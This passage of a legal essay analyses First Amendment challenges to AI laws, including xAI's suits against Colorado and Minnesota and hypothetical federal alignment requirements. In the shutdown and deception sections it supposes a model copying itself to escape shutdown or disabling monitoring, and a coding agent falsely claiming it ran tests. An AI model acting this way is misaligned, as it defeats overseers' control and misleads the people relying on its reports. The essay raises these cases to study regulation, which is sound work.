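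The ruling depended heavily on facts both sides accepted. Smith would design each site herself, with her own words and artwork, and she was willing to make other things for gay customers. The case did not concern her hiring. The Court also acknowledged that a great many goods and services raise no First Amendment question.

Ordinary anti-discrimination law regulates conduct, even when people carry out the conduct in words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates hiring even though it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

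Suppose a company has Grok score job applicants on a 100-point scale and automatically rejects everyone below 60. Nobody reads the scores as opinions; they only determine who is rejected, so they resemble the trading signals in *Vartuli*. A law against unjustified racial disparities in the scores regulates hiring, just as it would if a manager had scored the applicants with a checklist, so *303 Creative* gives xAI little support here.

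Suppose a student asks Grok whether affirmative action has helped black Americans. The reply discusses a political controversy, and the student can argue with it. If the reply counts as speech, a state that ordered Grok to answer "yes" would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. But SB 24-205 did not cover this conversation, because it applied to content about a particular person that somebody used as a basis for a consequential decision.

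In an intermediate case, Grok might write a paragraph about each applicant's strengths, which a recruiter reads and partly ignores. xAI has a stronger speech claim there, because the paragraph communicates ideas to someone who weighs them. Colorado could reply that a human recruitment consultant can't help a client discriminate, even through written advice. xAI also complains that the law would cover a judge who uses AI to list clerkship applicants by law school and grades. Perhaps it would, but the duty of reasonable care shouldn't require much for such a list.

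The strongest argument against Colorado is that Grok uses the same weights to score applicants and to answer the student, so retraining it to produce fairer scores might also change what it says about affirmative action. But xAI's own complaint cites a study in which Anthropic's engineers found that Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people in some simulated decisions, and looked at ways to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. If that works, a developer can fix a hiring tool without retraining the model. It could also forbid customers to use the model for hiring. xAI would need to show that no such measure would satisfy the duty of reasonable care.

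The Claude study also suggests that Colorado's law was less one-sided than xAI says. A model that gave lower scores to men or white applicants could also have broken the law's general rule, unless the exception for expanding an applicant pool applied.

### The equal protection argument

On 24 April the federal government joined the suit on xAI's side. The Civil Rights Act lets the government join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, and Colorado did not object. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups and by excusing some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

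This argument starts from the rule that a state needs an exceptionally strong reason to treat people differently because of their race, so it does not depend on whether Grok's output is speech. SB 24-205 did not require anyone to hire by race, but the department thinks it would have led companies to do something similar. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argues that outputs will inevitably show some disparities, that companies facing liability will adjust their systems to remove them, and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" as a result.

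The Supreme Court took a similar worry seriously in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than black ones and the city feared a lawsuit. The Court held that this was racial discrimination under federal employment law, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would lose such a suit. The justices did not decide whether rules against unintended disparities violate the Constitution.

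The worry is weaker when a company can reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race or sex. A developer that stops its model from marking applicants down for employment gaps applies the same rule to every applicant. SB 24-205 also covered only unlawful disparities, and federal law lets an employer keep a test that screens out more of one group than another if the job requires it.

The diversity exception was easier to attack because the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. But a judge could have rejected the exception and left the duty of care in place. Rejecting the exception would also have removed xAI's main evidence of viewpoint discrimination.

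### The December 2025 order

The intervention was the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law under an executive order of 11 December 2025, according to the National Law Review. In the order, President Trump said that states increasingly require companies to put ideological bias into their models. He said Colorado's law, for example, might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a disparity between groups. He set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

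The theory makes sense for statements of fact. If a state made chatbots report a lower crime rate than the police had recorded, developers would be misleading their customers on the state's orders. A job applicant's score is different because it is a prediction, often based on past decisions. If previous managers underrated women, a model trained on their decisions will probably underrate women too, and correcting that bias makes the score more accurate.

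Fairness sometimes reduces accuracy. A lender might have to ignore a detail that helps predict missed payments. Legislatures have long accepted that tradeoff, as Congress did when it barred lenders from discriminating by marital status. The lender has less information to use but is not deceived.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or a court to override it. Meanwhile, the administration has kept pressuring states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

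The administration may regret supporting xAI's speech claim. xAI argues that developers make value judgments at every stage of building a model and that the state may not override those judgments. If a court agrees, a developer with progressive values could use the ruling against federal officials who want its public chatbot to be less "woke".

### The repeal and the paused lawsuit

Colorado has not yet had to defend the law in court. In late April xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause, partly because legislators might replace the law before it took effect (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*). A magistrate judge granted the request on 27 April, barring Colorado from investigating or punishing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a ruling on the preliminary injunction xAI plans to request.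 The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

On 14 May Colorado repealed SB 24-205 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel (2026), *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*). The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new rules for 26 October (Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Once the state adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to request its injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. As of 16 November the docket showed no ruling on any of xAI's constitutional claims.

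### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, addresses a much narrower problem, AI nudification. Three women told legislators that a man they trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after a new editing feature launched, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

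Only one legislator voted against HF 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person. Nudifying means creating an image that shows an intimate part the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that it belongs to the person depicted. The law exempts images that depend on substantial human skill, such as careful work in Photoshop. The penalty can reach $500,000 for each "access, download, or use", and victims can also sue.

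xAI sued on 27 July. It accepts that Minnesota may act against the spread of fake nudes made without consent, but argues that the law is overbroad, meaning that it forbids too much lawful speech along with the harmful images. The state's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the buttocks, so a picture of someone in swimwear might count. The law has no exception for people who consent, or for political and medical images. A company can also be liable even if it forbids nudification and tries to stop it. xAI calculated that 100,000 banned images could cost a business $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*.

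### A tool or a picture

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that HF 1606 regulates a tool, not speech, citing *Corley* and the Third Circuit's ruling on gun files. The comparison is strained because people ran DeCSS, the program in *Corley*, to unlock a disc, but they use Grok's image tool to get a picture. An official has to look at that picture to know whether the company broke the law. A court will probably find the law content-based, at least for pictures that would otherwise be legal.

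Minnesota also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because it already bans them from nudifying real people. In *Garcia*, the judge let Character Technologies assert its users' rights. xAI's ban puts it in a more awkward position, but only in part, because it presumably does not object to a user putting a politician in swimming trunks, the kind of picture it says the law goes too far in banning.

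The state argues that the ban does not cover satire because it applies only to realistic images, and no parody is realistic enough. This confuses whether an image looks realistic with whether viewers would believe it. A picture of a senator as a shirtless strongman can show a realistic body and still be an obvious joke. The state also says that a satirist could make the picture in Photoshop, and so seems to concede that she may not be able to make it with Grok.

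The lack of a consent exception is harder to defend. If a woman uses Grok to make a nude image from a photo of herself, xAI could owe $500,000 even though she wanted the image. Minnesota replies that she can take a real nude photo instead. That might be enough under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny a judge would ask why the state didn't make an exception for consent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that Minnesota's supreme court had already shown legislators how to write such a law when it upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images under strict scrutiny. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version of HF 1606 but opposes the final one.

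Minnesota has a good reason for regulating the companies that make these tools. xAI wants the state to rely on laws like its existing deepfake statute and the federal Take It Down Act, but Molly Kelley, one of the women who testified, said in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that the harm happens when someone creates the image. More than half of victims never learn who did it, so punishing only the people who share images would leave many victims without a remedy. The state could also argue that software can't tell whether the person in a photo has consented. That would justify making companies ask for proof of consent, but it doesn't show that a total ban is necessary.

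### Why xAI lost, and what the appeals court did

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, a delay that Frank thought "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". Challengers to a Minnesota ban on prediction markets with the same start date had sued early enough to get a ruling before it took effect.

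Frank also found that the public interest favoured the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

In many courts, a plaintiff who shows a probable First Amendment violation has also shown irreparable harm. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, requires separate proof of that harm. In February 2026 it allowed the state's law on election deepfakes to stay in force during a lawsuit (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026).

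Techdirt found it odd that Frank doubted the harm was immediate when a single image could cost xAI half a million dollars. The criticism is fair, though xAI could have avoided the problem by suing in May. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok's features had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling, which suggests that xAI took the penalty seriously.

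xAI appealed on the day it lost. Frank refused to block the law during the appeal, but on 2 October the Eighth Circuit did so (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have doubted the law itself or only Frank's view of the harm.

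### Steering a model or banning an image

The two laws put different demands on a developer.

| | Colorado's SB 24-205 | Minnesota's HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Do not let users make a defined kind of image |
| What brings the law into play | Someone uses the output to decide about a person | What the picture shows |
| Ways to comply | Testing, changes to prompts, limits on use | A filter, or switching the feature off |
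| Liability for a careful company | Probably none | Up to $500,000 per use |
| Main speech objection | It could push a model's answers towards the state's opinions | It covers lawful pictures |

A ban on one category of output is easier to follow because the developer can block that category without changing other outputs. It is also a poor way to impose an opinion. Minnesota's law, for example, applies to fake nudes of Democrats and Republicans alike, whatever message the creator intended.

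A duty to steer outputs gives officials more room to influence opinions. A developer has to guess what the attorney general will consider biased, and a cautious one may change more than the law requires. Colorado's law reduced that danger by covering only decisions about individuals. If it had required all of Grok's answers to avoid disfavouring any group, it would have covered the student's question about affirmative action, and xAI's viewpoint claim would have been very strong.

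Minnesota's law has a clearer target than Colorado's, but its penalty still encourages companies to block too much. A developer that faces a $500,000 penalty for one mistake might refuse to edit any beach photo. The state could fix most of this problem by allowing edits made with consent, shortening the list of body parts and protecting companies that take reasonable care, which is all Colorado required of developers.

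## Which alignment requirements could survive in court

A legislature that wants safer AI models may ask for more than Colorado or Minnesota did. Suppose Congress passed a statute with seven requirements:

1. A developer must let the government or an approved auditor test its model in confidence.
2. A model must not give detailed help with biological weapons.
3. A model must accept shutdown and must not disable monitoring.
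4. A model must not deceive users.
5. A model must be truthful and politically neutral.
6. A developer must get approval before releasing a model.
7. A developer is liable for harm its model causes.

Congress could probably defend the rules on testing and shutdown, but a political neutrality requirement would almost certainly fail. Whether the other requirements survive depends heavily on their wording, especially on whether they cover the content a model produces or the actions it takes.

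### Acts and statements

Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Suppose a company's agent pays a bill from the wrong account by sending text to the bank's computer. Under *Corley* that instruction is not speech, so a law against unauthorised transfers regulates only the transfer.

The same goes for exported software. Mark and Scher cite *United States v. Alavi* (2008), in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech, but the judge upheld the indictment.

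Some acts consist of words that a person reads, such as an email in which an agent pretends to be from the IT department and asks an employee for her password. The email is part of a fraud, and the First Amendment doesn't protect words used to commit a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing an ice company because the union was pressing the company to join an illegal restraint of trade. By contrast, an agent that tells its user "I think this payment is a mistake" has only made a statement.

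A careful statute would name the acts it forbids, such as moving money, entering a network or deleting logs. A general duty to make models "behave safely" could cover opinions as well as fraud, and a developer would challenge it on that ground.

### Confidential testing

Testing a model is conduct. A court would probably apply rational-basis review to a requirement that developers allow it, or intermediate scrutiny if the tests made it harder to offer the model to the public. The fire code likewise regulates conduct rather than speech, even when it requires a newspaper to let inspectors into its newsroom.

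A developer has a better objection if it must also write an assessment of how dangerous its model is. It could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a duty to give opinions about harm to children. The objection is weaker, but still available, if the assessment is confidential, because the developer doesn't have to address the public. The simplest solution is for the evaluators to write the assessment, so that the developer provides only access and existing records.

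The Fourth Amendment may cause more trouble for alignment requirements than the First. Los Angeles required hotels to show the police their guest registers on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because the city could punish owners for refusing a demand that no neutral decision-maker had reviewed. Courts are more lenient about inspections of closely regulated industries, but the *Patel* majority recognized only four such industries, including mining and gun dealing. An AI developer could argue that unlimited access to its servers is more intrusive than access to a hotel's guest register.

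Testing also gives officials an opportunity for jawboning. An evaluator who works inside a company for months might remark that she finds its model's answers on immigration unhelpful. The company may change them to please her without its users knowing.

A safer clause would give accredited evaluators access "to measure the capabilities and behaviours listed in this section". It would bar them from scoring a model's political or religious opinions and require them to record any request to change its answers. It would also let the developer ask a judge to review a disputed demand before having to comply.

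### Help with biological weapons

A ban on help with biological weapons is content-based because it depends on the subject of the model's answer. If the answer is speech, or the reader has a right to receive it, a court would normally apply strict scrutiny. The government's interest in preventing mass death is compelling, so the argument would be about whether the ban covers more than it needs to, since a vaccine researcher may ask a model the same question as a terrorist.

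Paradis and Salib disagree sharply about how far the government may regulate models, but less about this clause. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws on a trained model's size, design or distribution, even though nobody can read the weights. A digital image is also unreadable until a computer decodes it, and the First Amendment protects music that has no literal meaning.

But Paradis is more accepting of legal limits on instructions. He points out that appeals courts have let the government punish people for spreading instructions on tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire. He thinks a law against AI systems producing such instructions "would have doctrinal support".

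Salib would uphold a ban on dangerous outputs more readily because he thinks they are nobody's speech. Under the intermediate or weaker scrutiny he prefers, Congress would not have to prove that it chose the least restrictive method. That could matter a great deal, because nobody can predict which answer will give a would-be attacker a missing step.

The law on instructions for crime gives the government only limited help. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and nearby states, let the suit go ahead, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended the book to help murderers. Similarly, a 1999 federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends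 the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one.

Both depend on what a human intended or knew. A developer usually doesn't know that a particular user is planning an attack, and no court has held that a model can have criminal intent. The government would therefore have to justify the ban by the danger of the information itself.

The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American human-rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. A federal statute banned "material support" for listed groups, including training. The Supreme Court found that the statute restricted the group's speech because of its content, but upheld the statute by six votes to three. The majority accepted that even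 peaceful training can free up a terrorist group's resources for violence, and did not require proof that any lesson would lead to an attack.

Mark and Scher argue that *Holder* allows the government to act against future harms that it cannot prove, and that help with biological weapons fits the precedent well. They are right that the government's interest is strong, since a recipe for a pathogen contributes to violence far more directly than the lessons in international law at issue in that case. But the statute in *Holder* covered only help coordinated with a listed group. The Court expressly declined to approve a ban on independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists. A chatbot that answers anyone who asks is closer to an independent speaker.

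*Holder* also weakens Paradis's point about instructions. He relies on appeals courts that used the *O'Brien* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny. The government asked for that test in *Holder*, and the Supreme Court refused to apply it because the law applied to the plaintiffs only when they communicated something. Congress should therefore write this clause on the assumption that a court will apply strict scrutiny.

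*Chiles v. Salazar* is less of an obstacle because a ban on help with anthrax, unlike Colorado's rule for counsellors, applies equally to users whatever cause they support. But after *Chiles*, Congress could not avoid the First Amendment by calling a model's answers "technical services".

The Court in *Holder* distinguished specialised knowledge, which the statute covered, from general knowledge, which it did not. Congress could borrow that distinction and require "reasonable measures to prevent specialised technical help that substantially increases a user's ability to make or spread a listed agent". The clause should exempt history, policy debate, general science and verified researchers. A model could then explain how vaccines work or why the Soviet Union had a weapons programme. Because the clause requires only reasonable measures, a company that took them would not be liable just because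 someone found a way around them.

### Shutdown and monitoring

A duty to keep control of a model mostly regulates conduct. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Regulators could check whether the off switch works without considering what opinions the model expresses, so the requirement should survive rational-basis review easily, and probably intermediate scrutiny too.

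The phrase "must accept shutdown" is riskier. Suppose a regulator asks a model whether it would be right to turn it off, and the model gives a thoughtful argument against it. Fining the developer for that answer would penalize an opinion. If the same model copies itself to another server to avoid being turned off, the regulator can act regardless of what the model said about shutdown. Engineers may reasonably treat the argument as a warning sign, but the law should apply only when the model copies itself or tries to.

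The evidence that loss of control is a real problem has become stronger. In September 2025, Mark and Scher could still write that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a congressman was pushing for rules on model containment after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A court that might have called loss of control speculative in 2025 would find that harder to do now.

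A developer could still argue that an order to switch a model off would cut off millions of people who use it to read and write. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) suggests that this argument would usually fail. New York officials tried to close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure didn't call for First Amendment scrutiny, since the state was responding to sexual conduct that had nothing to do with the books.

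Shutting down a model because it broke into a hospital's network resembles closing the bookstore in *Arcara* because of prostitution there. But two justices added that the case would be different if officials had used the prostitution as an excuse to close a shop whose books they disliked. If a model had recently embarrassed the president, its developer would want to see evidence of the break-in, in case officials were using it as an excuse too.

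A better clause would require developers "to maintain the ability to suspend a covered model, and to take reasonable measures to prevent it from disabling, evading or altering monitoring and shutdown controls". It should add that a statement about shutdown is not by itself a violation.

### Deceiving users

A ban on deceiving users, read literally, would stop a chatbot from bluffing at poker. It would also face a First Amendment obstacle in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such claims. The Supreme Court struck down the law. The six justices in the majority disagreed on which test to apply, but none thought the government may punish a statement merely because it is false.

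The government may still punish lies that cause specific kinds of harm, such as fraud and perjury. It also has much more freedom to act when a business misleads its customers, since misleading commercial speech gets no First Amendment protection. So the government's position is strongest when a model lies about the service the user is paying for. A coding agent that reports testing a program when it hasn't is much like a mechanic who charges for a brake inspection he never did.

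A developer would reply that models make unintended mistakes, and that even careful engineering can't prevent all of them. That is a good argument against automatic liability for every false sentence, but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care over a few important topics.

*Chiles* matters more for a chatbot that offers therapy. A state can forbid the chatbot to claim a licence it doesn't have, because the claim is false and a patient may rely on it. A state that bans chatbots from encouraging one choice about gender identity while allowing them to encourage another would have the same problem as Colorado. But Chiles's own words were obviously speech and a chatbot's replies may not be, so a developer challenging the ban would also have to show that they are.

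Congress could require reasonable care to prevent "materially false statements about whether the user is dealing with a person, what professional licences the service holds, or what actions it has taken for the user". An exception for games and fiction that the user has chosen would still allow bluffing at poker. The requirement would not cover many kinds of deception, including a model flattering its user or arguing dishonestly about politics. That is a real loss for safety, but a broader requirement would probably protect nobody, because a court would block it.

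### Truth and political neutrality

A general duty to be truthful has the problem from *Alvarez*, and it would also require someone in the government to keep an official list of true answers, or at least decide disputes about them. That is a serious problem for questions such as the causes of inflation or the origin of a virus, where experts may disagree and officials may have something to hide, though it may be harmless for facts like the boiling point of water.

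Neutrality would probably fare worse. In *Tornillo* the Court refused to impose a fairness duty on newspapers, and the *Moody* majority thought that Texas could not regulate feeds to correct their political balance. Supporters could say that a neutrality requirement isn't viewpoint discrimination, because it requires a model to be fair to everyone. They might cite *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), in which the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine, a rule that made broadcasters cover public issues and give each side fair treatment. But the Court relied on the shortage of radio frequencies, which meant that most people who wanted to broadcast couldn't, and a company doesn't need a frequency to offer a chatbot.

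An official would also have to decide which opinions deserve to be included. For example, she would have to decide whether a model that explains vaccination must give equal space to people who think vaccines contain microchips. If she says no, she has made a judgment about viewpoints. It is probably a sensible one, but her successor might decide differently.

The government would have the best chance of defending an alignment requirement if courts ruled that a chatbot's output isn't speech and that readers have no right to receive it, but the same ruling would let the next government require the opposite bias.

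Congress could instead enforce what companies promise. A narrow clause might forbid a developer "to misrepresent the results of a named test of its model's accuracy or political balance". The developer could still publish no results, or sell a model that openly favours one party. The clause would add little to ordinary false-advertising law, but a court would probably uphold it.

### Approval before release

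A licensing rule for speech is a prior restraint, and courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication. A publisher who faces punishment afterward can still publish the work and then defend it in court. Under a licensing rule, the public may never see the work, and the official who reviews it has more to lose by approving something dangerous than by rejecting something harmless.

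*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the main case on how to limit that official's power. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without doing so, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It did not forbid film licensing altogether, but it required three safeguards:

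- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected.
- The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Mark and Scher (2025) apply this law to AI. They consider a licensing system modelled partly on how the government certifies aircraft and approves new drugs. A developer would have to make a case for its model's safety, and could need permission before training the model, before publishing its weights, and before letting customers use it over the internet.

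They think government classification of dangerous AI research would be much harder to defend than licensing, because it would ban scientists from publishing their own findings. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and later courts have often treated that phrase as the test. The government had a rare success in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

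Licensing seems safer to Mark and Scher. If the safety tests do not depend on the content of speech, the licence only has to survive intermediate scrutiny. If they do, the government can try to satisfy strict scrutiny by citing *Holder* and by basing narrow limits on the risk policies that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish.

They slightly overstate one advantage when they write that a content-neutral system needs no procedural safeguards. They cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which campaigners for legal marijuana challenged the city's permit rules for large events. The Supreme Court held that Chicago didn't have to follow *Freedman*, because permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. But the Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let judges review their decisions. A rule that let an agency reject any model it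 considered "unsafe" might not meet that requirement.

Mark and Scher also acknowledge that a rule that looks neutral might change what a model says about politics, which is a good objection to their own plan. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious on unrelated topics, and that safety training can worsen some political biases. Mark and Scher hope that better engineering will prevent these side effects. In the meantime, a regulator should let the developer choose how to pass the test, so that the government never prescribes the training.

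Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to the whole system because it restricts the release of model weights, which he considers a compilation of speech. A court that sees weights as a working tool would apply a less demanding standard. Most likely, a court would take a middle position, avoiding the question of what weights are and asking whether the agency is judging the model's ability to do damage or the ideas it expresses.

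*Freedman* fits AI awkwardly because models take longer to assess than films. A judge can watch a film in an afternoon, but testing whether a model can help someone design a virus may take months, and if the government runs out of time, the model goes on sale. Putting the burden of proof on the government therefore makes a licence easier to defend in court but less useful for safety. Hashim (2026) makes a related complaint in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that a draft Anthropic circulated in Congress might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

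Under a workable compromise, the agency's deadline would start only once the developer had handed over a complete set of test results. The agency would then have, say, 45 days to approve the model or ask a federal court to block it. To block the model, the agency would have to prove that it exceeded a published capability limit. The court could grant a short extension if the agency showed a specific danger. Officials could not consider the viewpoints expressed in the model's outputs at any stage.

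### Liability for harm

Liability is the easiest requirement to defend when an agent's acts, rather than its speech, cause the harm. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers named a source after their reporters had promised not to, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not exempt the newspapers from the general law on broken promises. A developer whose agent empties a stranger's bank account would have an even weaker speech defence.

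Statements are different because the reader decides what to do with them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, partly because it feared that liability for mistaken ideas would discourage people from publishing. AI developers will cite *Winter* often. An injured user can reply that the publisher didn't write the book, while the developer built the system that wrote the answer. She can also argue that a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can respond to her photograph and follow-up questions.

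A general clause on "harm" would let someone sue because an accurate answer persuaded him to leave his church. Congress could avoid this by making developers liable for damage when their systems enter a computer, transfer property or operate equipment without permission. It could leave harm from statements to the existing law of fraud, negligence and defamation, including the protections from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, would then plausibly be constitutional for those unauthorized acts, though Congress might reject it for economic reasons.

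### The three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
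|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Federal standards | None that bind developers | Approval before release | Models must meet government standards |
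| Most exposed to | A challenge to an order blocking a model | A prior-restraint challenge | A challenge to the standards or the limits on growth |

The FRONTIER Act carries the least First Amendment risk because it requires the least of developers. According to Policy Gradients, its July version would require them to publish a report on each new advanced model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. The duty to publish raises the same questions as *xAI v. Bonta*. The July version would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That wording is close to Justice Stewart's in the Pentagon Papers case, which should help the government, though a right to a court hearing within days of an order would help more.

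The MONITOR Act is the most vulnerable to a challenge under *Freedman*, because it would prevent anyone from releasing an advanced model without approval. Whether it survived would depend on details such as how long the regulator can take, what it must prove and whether it can consider anything besides measured danger. Hashim and colleagues say that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, it might improve developers' position in one way, because they could challenge a refused licence in court, unlike a private request.

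The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to control how models behave, and much of it is fairly likely to survive in court. Its liability rule rightly targets unintended *actions* that models take against third parties, but the final text should specify whether a defamatory email counts as an action. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power is narrow enough to defend if the government has to produce evidence. The ordinary power to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous is looser and would need published limits.

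Government evaluators working inside companies would need their own rules, for the same reasons that confidential testing does. The SAFE draft would put officials closer to a developer's daily decisions than either of the other bills would, so recording what officials ask for matters most under that draft.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, limit how fast a developer's models improve or what goes into building them. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Paradis's argument is strongest against these limits. He could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. Developers need computing power to build language models, just as newspapers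 need paper and ink to print. A cap on computing power would limit how good a model a company can build, regardless of what the company wants the model to say.

The comparison is limited because Minnesota had singled out the press, and in practice mostly a few large newspapers, without a good reason. A cap that covered every powerful system, including ones that design proteins or control machines, would target capability rather than publishing. Paradis confines his argument to language models. The government would have a weaker case if it capped only chatbots, or if it let the center exempt companies whose models it liked. A rule that people must supervise automated research looks safer than even a broad cap, because it restricts only how a company does its research.

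Most of the SAFE draft would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost immediately. A developer that sued early would find few finished standards to challenge, and a judge might dismiss the suit as premature. The draft's first real test in court could therefore be a challenge to an emergency order against one model, with the government claiming an immediate danger and the developer asking to see the evidence.
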